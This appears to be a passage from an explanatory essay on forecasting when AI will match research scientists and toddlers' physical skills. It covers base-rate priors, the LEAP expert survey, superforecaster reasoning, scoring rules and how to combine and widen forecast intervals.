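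The basic model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Each failure then lowers the estimate of that chance. The simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, begins by treating every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This implies that in 1956 there was a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, *p*, based on reference classes. After *m* years without success, the probability of success within *n* more is

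1 − (*b* + *m*) / (*b* + *m* + *n*), where *b* = 1/*p* − 1.

The number *b* has the same effect as adding *b* years of failure before research began. Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300, which makes *b* 299. After 70 years of failure from 1956 to 2026, the probability of success in the next ten years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

| Basis for the first-year chance | *p* | Probability in the next ten years |
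|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 12% |
| Ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |

Davidson considers ambitious technologies the most relevant class, but different readings of that class change the estimate more than twentyfold. The years of failure change it much less. With *p* at 1/300, the probability of success was 3.2% in the first ten years of research and is still 2.6% for the next ten years, after decades of failure. The fact that researchers have been trying for 70 years is therefore a weak argument against AGI arriving soon.

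Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted trials by calendar year, 8% when he counted them by growth in research effort, and 15% when he counted them by growth in computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%.

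Direct evidence should quickly outweigh a prior this vague. With *p* at 1/300, its 80% interval runs from 2067 to about 5350, so it hardly favours any particular century. It also leaves out everything AI can already do. At the end of 2025, the formula would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.3% chance of being proved in 2026, based on the rate for notable conjectures and the 166 years since 1859. Davidson warns that the method isn't useful when a forecaster can measure progress towards a goal and extrapolate it, as people have done with the number of transistors on a chip.

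Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move the prior. A probability of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37. Suppose the recent proofs and METR's time horizons are 20 times as likely if AI will reach scientist-level research ability within ten years as if it won't. The odds become 20 to 37, a probability of 35%. Suppose also that the results from robots are only five times as likely if AI will reach the toddler milestone within ten years as if it won't. The probability of that milestone then rises to 12%. The 20 and the 5 are invented for illustration, but Davidson's method is too coarse to separate the two milestones, so almost any difference between their forecasts has to come from direct evidence.

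### A superforecaster chooses a base rate

FRI's interview with Dan Mayland shows how a professional superforecaster does this. Mayland also works on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's repeated survey about the future of AI. One LEAP question was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030.

Mayland first checked what counted as ride-hailing, whether the official definition of a self-driving car might change, and whether Waymo's competitors would publish the data needed to settle the question. He started from FRI's estimate of 0.27% for late 2024, and Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that the share was doubling every year. His medians were therefore 2.2% for 2027, after three doublings, and 17.3% for 2030, after six.

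He tested them with a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and working out why. It might prove too low if regulators were relaxed and Elon Musk turned existing cars into robotaxis almost overnight. An accident followed by a regulatory backlash could make it too high. A single year without growth would halve the 2030 figure.

The panel's experts gave a median of 7.3% for 2027, which matches the share tripling each year (0.27 × 3³). They and Mayland therefore disagree about the growth rate. Mayland suspected that he gave more weight than they did to regulation and physical obstacles, and compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025, but Hubbard reports that in California they rose only 50% in the year to September 2026. New cities will have made growth faster nationally than in California, but the slowdown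 still favours Mayland's figure over the experts'.

The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and has accepted a solution to one, the Poincaré conjecture. One success in 25 years gives a chance of about 4% a year, or 18% over five years. Mayland rejected that rate because the problems are much older than the prize, around 100 years on average. One success in about 700 problem-years gives the six remaining problems a combined chance of less than 1% a year, or 4% over five years.

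Mayland gave 2027 a 2% chance because the institute accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The biggest influence on his forecasts for later dates was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He settled on 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it, partly because of Moravec's paradox.

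Press reports had suggested Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's proof came in September 2026, about 20 months after the remark, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Hassabis was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. Both base rates would have been poor guides. The answer for 2030 could still be no, because a proof published in 2027 can't qualify before 2029, and if approval takes seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, it will come in 2034. Forecasters who gave 2030 a low probability would then score well, even if they had badly underestimated AI.

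## What do experts and forecasters predict, and how accurate have they been?

Mayland is only one forecaster. Surveys combine the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, so one unusual opinion has less effect, but a small change in how a question is worded can shift the results by decades.

### Every task or every job?

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published papers on AI. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning machines that could take over every occupation.

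Taken literally, these answers contradict each other. A job is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was decades later. Perhaps people think of something small and well defined when they read "task", but when they read "occupation" they also think of everything a list of tasks leaves out, such as dealing with difficult colleagues.

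The scientist milestone can be worded either way. A survey that asked when AI will design experiments, analyse data and write papers would probably get an earlier date than one that asked when AI will replace research scientists. (Being a toddler isn't an occupation, so the toddler milestone may escape this particular problem.)

Sarma and colleagues report that experts' predicted dates have moved earlier from one survey to the next. But each survey questions different people, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has changed their mind. LEAP is meant to solve this by surveying the same people repeatedly.

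### What the LEAP panel expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

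The eighth survey, or wave, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
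| Year that figure reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts also gave a 25% probability of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100. If one person held all the median views, they would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% probability (0.8 × 0.5), and their median date without the assumption would be in the late 2050s. Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI therefore makes it sound several years closer than they think.

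LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

LEAP's definition of AGI is mostly a higher standard than the scientist rule, which covers five fields of research and requires AI to match working scientists rather than the best tenth. So a panelist could expect AGI in 2050 and still expect AI to pass the scientist rule in 2040. But because LEAP's definition has a 90% threshold, a system could meet it while being bad at choosing research questions, which might make up less than a tenth of a scientist's tasks. The 2050 median is therefore best read as a rough upper estimate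 of when the panel expects scientist-level research ability.

### Forecasts about robots

For the second wave, in August and September 2025, panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's experts would still call each of seven weaknesses a serious limitation of AI at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert forecast was 50% for embodiment and robotics and 30% for shallow reasoning, an order consistent with Moravec's paradox. Experts' forecasts for embodiment varied widely, with a quarter of them predicting 30% or less and another quarter predicting 75% or more.

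In their written reasons, the panelists repeat the arguments over robot data. One optimist argued that a Waymo car is basically a robot on wheels, so navigating the physical world must be manageable. A roboticist on the panel described the field as "severely data restricted".

The median expert also predicted that in 2030 about half the panel would see serious limits in AI's ability to generalise, and 55% would see them in its ability to notice its own errors and keep learning. Research needs both abilities, so the experts did not think AI could become a scientist just by solving hard problems.

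Forecasts of household robots are easier to compare with the toddler milestone. A comment on the blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* collects several of these forecasts. An expert panel in 2020 and 2021 estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated ten years later, though it is hard to picture what that would look like. In December 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected robots that can do various household chores to arrive in mid-2032.

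Doing household chores is a different test from matching a toddler's physical skills. A robot could load dishwashers in 2032 without being able to climb stairs or copy a new action after one demonstration, and a robot that passed the toddler rule might still handle dishes badly. The Metaculus date is mainly useful for placing a moderately capable household robot within several years rather than several decades.

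Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, in a copy from June 2026, predicts how employment in manual work will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. One professional forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, wrote that humanoids are still experimental because of their cost, limited speed and poor dexterity. Another, Yann Riviere, noted that eliminating seven million jobs would take an enormous number of robots, whatever each one could do. A third commenter expected real effects soon. Only Saloky's point about speed and dexterity bears directly on the toddler milestone, because a single robot is enough to reach it.

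### Forecasts that reality has overtaken

The panel is too young for most of its forecasts to have reached their deadlines, but AI has already passed several of its medians.

| What panelists forecast | When | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
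| Best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 98% on the harder fourth tier in 2026 |
| Longest task completed 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

The programming result is the most striking, because one new model reached the five-year forecast almost at once, but it is also the least reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* attributes the score to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the jump in the score overstates how much AI had improved.

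The FrontierMath forecasts are harder to excuse. The panelists knew the best model solved 19% of the problems in April 2025, and only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. The question excludes the fourth tier, which contains the hardest problems, but a model that solves nearly all of those should have little trouble with the easier ones.

The time-horizon forecasts show how the experts went wrong. The best measurement at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December. That would take 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's original estimate of the doubling time. In effect, the median expert extended a trend that was already out of date. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the forecast for the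 end of December.

For later years, the experts expected a sharp slowdown. Their forecasts of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours sometime in 2030 imply one doubling every 29 to 39 months. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach 8 hours in about February 2027. Progress could still slow down, but the median expert seems to have assumed a slowdown by default, without any sign of one in the data.

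Earlier forecasters made the same kind of error. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, experts and superforecasters predicted AI scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute later found that both groups had underestimated progress on all three tests.

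This record may make forecasters look worse than they are. If a forecast says AI will reach a milestone in 2030, it can be proved too late as soon as AI reaches the milestone, but it can't be proved too early until 2030 has passed. The first results from any long-term survey will therefore tend to show that people underestimated progress. Forecasts with short deadlines largely avoid this problem. Those for 2026 were also too low, but the table includes only two of them.

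A program or an examiner can also check the answers to all of these tests. Forecasters have predicted dates that were too late for verifiable tasks, so it makes sense to move their dates earlier for solving stated problems. We have no comparable record of forecasts about choosing research questions, and the same correction could easily be a mistake there.

### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

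The panel's best-known forecast about research should have been easy to score by now. In Wave 2, 277 experts answered the same question as Mayland, about AI solving one of the problems or substantially helping to solve one. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

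| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median's score if yes | Median's score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

AI then produced or helped produce proofs for two of the problems in about ten weeks. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations came from 10,000 autonomous agents directed by its mathematicians. The Riemann proof followed in November. The median forecast for 2027 was badly wrong if these proofs count, but it will score almost perfectly if they don't count in time.

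Murphy and colleagues print the full rule, which has two parts. First, the Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that a solution was found by AI or by people who testify that they had substantial help from AI. Second, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably couldn't have been produced without it.

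The second part should be easy to satisfy for Navier–Stokes if OpenAI's account of the agents' work is right, although the specialists would have to consider how much the agents owed to earlier human ideas. It is less clear whether the Riemann proof would satisfy it. As Yates reported, Levent Alpöge wrote that he found the proof "working with Claude", but five number theorists could reasonably disagree about whether he would have found it without Claude's suggestion.

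The difficulty is in the first part. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses the Riemann announcement. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute's position is that formal verification alone does not satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

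LEAP's rule requires a report that someone has found a solution and doesn't mention the award of a prize. Someone who expected a "yes" could argue that the institute has almost reported one already, and someone who expected a "no" could reply that the institute clearly hasn't accepted it. Many of the panelists with low forecasts assumed, like Mayland, that the prize rules and their two-year wait applied, which would rule out a "yes" by the end of 2027.

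We can therefore learn more from the panelists' written reasons than from their probabilities. Two people might both have answered 5% for 2027, one because the prize takes years to award and the other because AI could not produce the "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that these problems need. Both would get the same Brier score and count as equally good forecasters, even though the first may turn out to be right and the second was wrong within about a year. One panelist quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

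### Errors in the other direction

Forecasts about machines in the physical world, such as Moravec's for household robots and the car companies' for driverless cars, have more often been too early. Most of the early dates came from people who were building or selling the machines, whereas the late dates for software came from surveys and tournaments. Company leaders have been more optimistic than the LEAP panel about software too, so the difference may be mostly due to who was forecasting, rather than a general tendency to underestimate software and overestimate robots.

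Brooks has deliberately predicted slower progress than the optimists, and his predictions have held up well so far. He has publicly graded his dated predictions since 2018, which very few forecasters do. He argues more generally that the technologies that reshaped the world economy, from sailing ships to container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale deployment to do it.

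His record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates for robots in every home, but it is weaker evidence about when one robot will match a two-year-old. Sceptics have also been wrong about dexterity, as Brooks and Holson both were about Holson's household challenges. These were individuals' judgements rather than survey medians, so they don't establish a pattern, but they show that forecasts about physical skills can be too late as well as too early.

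### When a share of votes becomes a probability

LEAP's most disputed question was about three scenarios for the end of 2030. Each scenario describes many abilities at once, and the table shows only the parts about research and household robots.

| Scenario | Research | Household robots | Average expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | 28% |
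| Moderate progress | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid but unrevolutionary advances | Do the same chores in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people | About 49% |
| Rapid progress | AI compresses years of research into days, weeks or months | Do dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world | 23% |

Murphy and colleagues originally reported the last figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario when surveyed in December 2030. A blogger who writes as titotal explained why the difference matters, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, as it acknowledges in a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

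Suppose a panelist sees a 30% chance that AI will advance so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that only 5% will. The average share is 30.5% (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5), which happens to be close to the panelist's probability of rapid progress, but the most likely share is 5%. Panelists weren't told which of these to give, so two with identical beliefs could answer 30 and 5. The panel's average answer of 23% might therefore be near the experts' real probability or well below it, and the answers don't show which.

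Critics also objected to the label "slow". If a survey includes household robots in its slowest scenario, people may take that as a hint about what is normal and adjust their answers upwards. The Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for such robots suggests that this scenario was already fairly ambitious. But LEAP told panelists to choose the best overall match, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

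A bigger problem for dating the two milestones is that every scenario pairs progress in research with progress in robotics. In mathematics, AI in 2026 has already gone beyond the slow scenario, finding new solutions to some of the hardest problems. But Epoch AI still put cleaning a kitchen among the tasks where robots face severe limits even in the lab. If that gap persists, panelists in 2030 will have to choose between a scenario that is right about research and one that is right about robots.

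Summaries can also oversimplify a survey's findings. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary of Wave 5 called superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it runs the platform that identifies many new superforecasters, but checking the full report is worthwhile for any survey.

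### Who answers, and for what reward?

LEAP's organisers chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, who are not necessarily the people most likely to be right. The four professional groups gave similar answers, so including more or fewer economists would probably change the results little. But robotics is not one of the groups, and people who build robot hands might give quite different dates for the toddler milestone, either because they know the obstacles or because they are invested in overcoming them.

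Forecasters with a good track record on other subjects may not be much better at predicting AI progress either. Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts by members of the public were only weakly related to the forecasters' accuracy in earlier studies. On the Millennium Prize question, the less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress, which was closer to the truth if the recent proofs count.

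LEAP pays prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. Its scoring rules are designed so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe, although Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for a few winners can encourage extreme answers. A larger problem is that the project is planned to last three years, so nobody can win a prize during it for being right about 2050. Where no outside data will exist, LEAP plans to score forecasts using the panel's later judgement or by comparing each person's answers with everyone else's. Either method could reward people for guessing what other panellists think.

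Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, is another risk. Panelists forecasting the share of US working hours that AI would assist in 2030 saw a current figure of 2%, which a revised study later put at around 4.1%. Their median forecast of 18% was nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the revised one, and they might well have gone higher if they had started from 4.1%. The 1.5-hour starting point for time horizons may also have held those forecasts down.

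The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both the first and eighth waves raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on average, but only modestly given the nine months of rapid progress in between. On a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Wave 8 closed four months before the first of the Millennium Prize proofs and nearly six months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so the wave's median of 2050 reflects neither.

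## Why are the intervals so wide, and how wide should they be?

The middle half of the LEAP panel's forecast for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065, and that leaves out a 20% probability that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. A few modest uncertainties, multiplied together, are enough to produce a range this wide, so it doesn't mean the experts know nothing. A forecaster can work out roughly how wide the range should be.

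### Where the uncertainty comes from

A forecaster can be wrong about six things, and they affect the two milestones differently.

| What is uncertain | Scientist-level research | A toddler's physical skills | Matters more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the milestone means | One field or five, with or without laboratory work | Matching toddlers or being useful to adults | Scientist |
| Where AI is now | Good tests of several parts of the job | No test against real children | Toddler |
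| How far it has to go | Nobody knows what task length is equivalent to a scientist's job | Testers could measure two-year-olds directly | Scientist |
| How fast it is moving | Doubling times of about 3.6 to 7 months | Perhaps 3.6 to 20 months | Toddler |
| Whether the trend will bend | AI may speed up AI research a great deal | Physical trials limit the speed-up | Scientist |
| Which method to trust | Trends and expert medians are about 20 years apart | Every method is vague, but their central dates are closer | Scientist |

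Even with a fixed definition, the framing of a survey question can change the answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median was 20 years. Others estimated the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and their median was 30%.

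Errors in measuring today's AI have a fairly small effect on forecasts, at least for software. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise the models' time horizons by 28–47%, which is about half a doubling, or two months at the recent pace. The choice of tasks matters far more, because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference is 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years at seven months per doubling.

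The pace of progress is harder to estimate for robots. METR compared domains and found none where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its comparison included very few where AI's horizon was still short. It therefore couldn't tell whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate, which is the most important question for forecasting the toddler milestone.

The evidence on whether the trend will change slope is also open to interpretation. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence behind its estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

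### How modest uncertainties multiply

In the simplest forecast, the wait is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the doubling time. The table combines three possible gaps with three doubling times: the recent one for software, the historical one for software, and the one for self-driving.

| Doubling time | 3 doublings | 6 doublings | 9 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 11 months | 22 months | 2.7 years |
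| 7 months | 21 months | 3.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 20 months | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |

The longest wait is nearly 17 times the shortest, although the gaps differ only threefold and the doubling times less than sixfold. The top two rows are the most plausible for the scientist milestone, but none of the nine waits is easy to rule out for the toddler milestone.

The corners of the table exaggerate the range, because a forecaster would have to be badly wrong about both numbers in the same direction to reach them. Suppose the best estimates are six doublings and seven months per doubling, and the 80% interval for each runs from half the estimate to double it. Multiplying the extremes gives waits from 10.5 months to 14 years. But if the two errors are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both numbers fall below their intervals, and the same chance that both fall above. If each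 error also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval for the wait runs from 16 months to just over nine years, which is a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7, on either side of the best estimate of 42 months.

This interval extends about two years before the central date and nearly six years after it. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the wait shrinks by 21 months, but if it is half as fast, the wait grows by 42 months.

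A speed-up or a halt would affect the two ends of the interval differently. The next table adds a one-in-five chance of each to the same forecast.

| Assumption | 10% probability within | 50% within | 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.3 years | 3.5 years | 9.3 years |
| 20% chance that the pace doubles at once | 1.1 years | 3.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 20% chance of a ten-year halt starting in two years | 1.3 years | 4.0 years | 14.5 years |

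Allowing for a possible speed-up moves every date a little earlier. The early end moves by only a few months because it is already so close. Allowing for a possible halt doesn't change the early end, but it makes the late end more than five years later. A forecaster who thinks a war, a ban or a chip shortage could stop progress for a decade should therefore have a long late tail, even if their median is early.

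The speed-up from AI-driven research is more relevant to the scientist milestone. A halt could delay both milestones, but a ban on training larger models might slow robotics less, because people could keep improving robot hands and collecting recordings.

### Disagreement between experts and doubt within them

When many experts give ranges, the combined spread has two parts. Each expert is unsure, and the experts also disagree with one another. Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance:

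total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their average forecasts

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Suppose one expert expects a milestone in 2035 and another in 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The average of their variances is 25. Each expected date is five years from the midpoint, so their disagreement adds another 25. The combined forecast has a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about seven years.

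LEAP's split is almost as even. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variance to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts came to agree but each stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation would still be 70% of its present size (√0.49). Relying on one trusted expert therefore hides much of the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

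The split is similar for a physical question and a scientific one.

| Question | Middle half of the combined forecast | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 7–46% | 47% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 8–54% | 52% |

Neither question asks for the date of an ability, so the split could be different for the two milestones.

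Economists who forecast the US economy in late 2025 and early 2026 disagreed much less. About 84% of the variance in their forecasts of economic growth for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. The share that came from disagreement rose at longer range on some questions but not others. In the economists' forecasts of how many adults would be working or looking for work, it rose from 12% for 2030 to 40% for 2050. In LEAP's drug forecasts, it fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

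### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

A forecaster can combine several forecasts for one milestone by averaging either their dates or their probabilities. Averaging the dates means taking the mean of, say, the forecasts' 90% dates. Averaging the probabilities means taking the mean of the forecasts' probabilities for each year, which produces a combined forecast called a mixture.

Averaging dates can be very misleading, because nothing limits how late a date can be. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years. The mean was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski's figures, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

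The problem is harder to notice when the inputs are sensible. The combined forecasts below use a trend, a comparable case and a survey or forecasting platform for each milestone. The weights and many of the ranges are illustrative.

| Milestone | Input | Weight | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Trend in task length | 70% | 2029 | 2031 | 2037 |
| | Past ambitious technologies | 10% | 2031 | 2041 | 2080 |
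| | LEAP experts on AGI | 20% | 2034 | 2050 | 2087 |
| | **Averaging dates** | | 2030 | 2036 | 2051 |
| | **Averaging probabilities** | | 2029 | 2032 | 2057 |
| Toddler | Trend in physical tasks | 20% | 2028 | 2031 | 2045 |
| | Self-driving cars | 50% | 2031 | 2039 | 2059 |
| | Metaculus on household robots | 30% | 2028 | 2032 | 2043 |
| | **Averaging dates** | | 2030 | 2035 | 2051 |
| | **Averaging probabilities** | | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |

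The scientist trend adds a year for the trial to the 42-month forecast. The second row uses Davidson's method and includes the invented evidence that raised the ten-year probability to 35%. The LEAP row extends the panel's published quartiles and keeps the panel's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

Nobody has measured the doubling time for the toddler trend, so the estimate is ten months, give or take a factor of three. The self-driving row uses the dates implied by matching today's robots to self-driving cars in 2015, 2007 and 1987. The Metaculus median is for robots that do household chores, and the range around it is a guess.

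For the scientist milestone, averaging the probabilities gives an 80% interval 28 years wide, compared with 21 years for averaging the dates. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, because if either the trend or the panel is right, the other is wrong by decades. Averaging the dates assumes their errors cancel out. It also puts the median in 2036, when success is very likely according to the trend but still unlikely according to the panel. For the toddler milestone, the three inputs overlap so much that the two methods give nearly the same answer.

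The late end of the scientist interval depends heavily on the LEAP row, the most pessimistic input. Without that row, the interval would end in 2041 instead of 2057, while the median would move by only about a year. There is a good case for leaving the row out, because the panel's definition of AGI is mostly stricter than the scientist rule and its forecasts predate the autumn's proofs. The scientist interval would then be 12 years wide, half the width of the toddler interval, which is consistent with the evidence being better for research than for physical skills. But a forecaster who keeps the row should also restore the panel's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, which moves the late end to about 2065.

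Murphy and colleagues note that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts can itself be badly calibrated. The resulting interval is usually too wide, because each forecaster has already allowed for being wrong and the mixture adds the disagreement between forecasters on top.

A mixture also changes little when a sceptic becomes more confident. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method is better if the sceptic's confidence is justified, but worse if the sceptic is overconfident, as people often are.

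### How often do people's intervals contain the truth?

In *The three faces of overconfidence*, Collins quotes research finding that people's 90% intervals in experiments routinely contain the right answer less than half the time. Psychologists call this overprecision. It differs from optimism because an interval can be too narrow without being too early or too late.

Professional experience doesn't eliminate overconfidence. For decades, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for probabilities about the US economy. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that they were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, and that they showed little sign of an optimistic bias.

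Overconfidence depends heavily on how far ahead people are forecasting. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares the uncertainty economists stated in the same survey with their actual errors from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times the variance the economists had stated. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists tended to be slightly underconfident. The estimates are imprecise, though, and for inflation they are compatible with no overconfidence.

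If the variance of forecast errors is two to four times what the intervals imply, the intervals should be 1.4 to 2 times as wide, because width scales with the square root of variance. On a log scale, this would widen the 80% interval around the 42-month forecast from 1.3–9.3 years to 0.9–14 years with the smaller correction, or 0.5–25 years with the larger. The correction is based on economists' two-year forecasts, which may be a poor guide to AI, but METR's 2025 interval for reaching a one-month horizon also looks too narrow.

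*Wide of the Mark*, however, found that people's distributions were too wide when they were asked about chance events whose true probabilities were known. Overprecision may therefore come from mistaken beliefs about how the world works, rather than a general habit of drawing ranges too narrowly. If so, widening every interval by a fixed amount would not correct those beliefs, and a forecaster may do better to add a rival method to the mixture.

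Practice probably also reduces overconfidence. In a three-year geopolitical tournament with thousands of forecasters, confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%. Those questions resolved regularly, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. People predicting when AI will match a toddler's physical skills don't have dozens of such milestones to practise on.

### When an interval is too wide to use

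An interval from 2027 to 2150 would probably contain both milestones, but it would be too wide to help anyone choose between two plans. One standard scoring rule penalises intervals both for being wide and for missing the true date. For an 80% interval, the penalty is one point for each year of width, plus ten points for each year by which the true date falls outside it.

For the scientist milestone, the trend's interval of 2029–2037 is 8 years wide and the mixture's interval of 2029–2057 is 28 years wide. If the milestone arrives in 2034, they score 8 and 28, and the lower score is better. If it arrives in 2045, the narrow interval scores 88 and the wide one still scores 28. The narrow interval scores better unless the milestone arrives after 2039, so a forecaster should choose it only if a later date seems unlikely enough.

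Most decisions depend on one part of the distribution. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of plausible scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities, and they point out that a probability alone doesn't show whether a particular action would change it. But some people can only plan around the date. Someone starting a six-year doctorate, for example, mainly wants to know whether AI will match working scientists by the end of 2032.

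The mixture gives that a probability of about 51%, compared with 37% for the toddler milestone, even though the two 80% intervals look similar. If the trend's weight falls from 70% to 50% and the other two inputs each gain 10 points, the 51% drops to about 40%. A student who would make the same choice at 40% as at 51% doesn't need a narrower forecast.

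## Which evidence would narrow the forecasts most?

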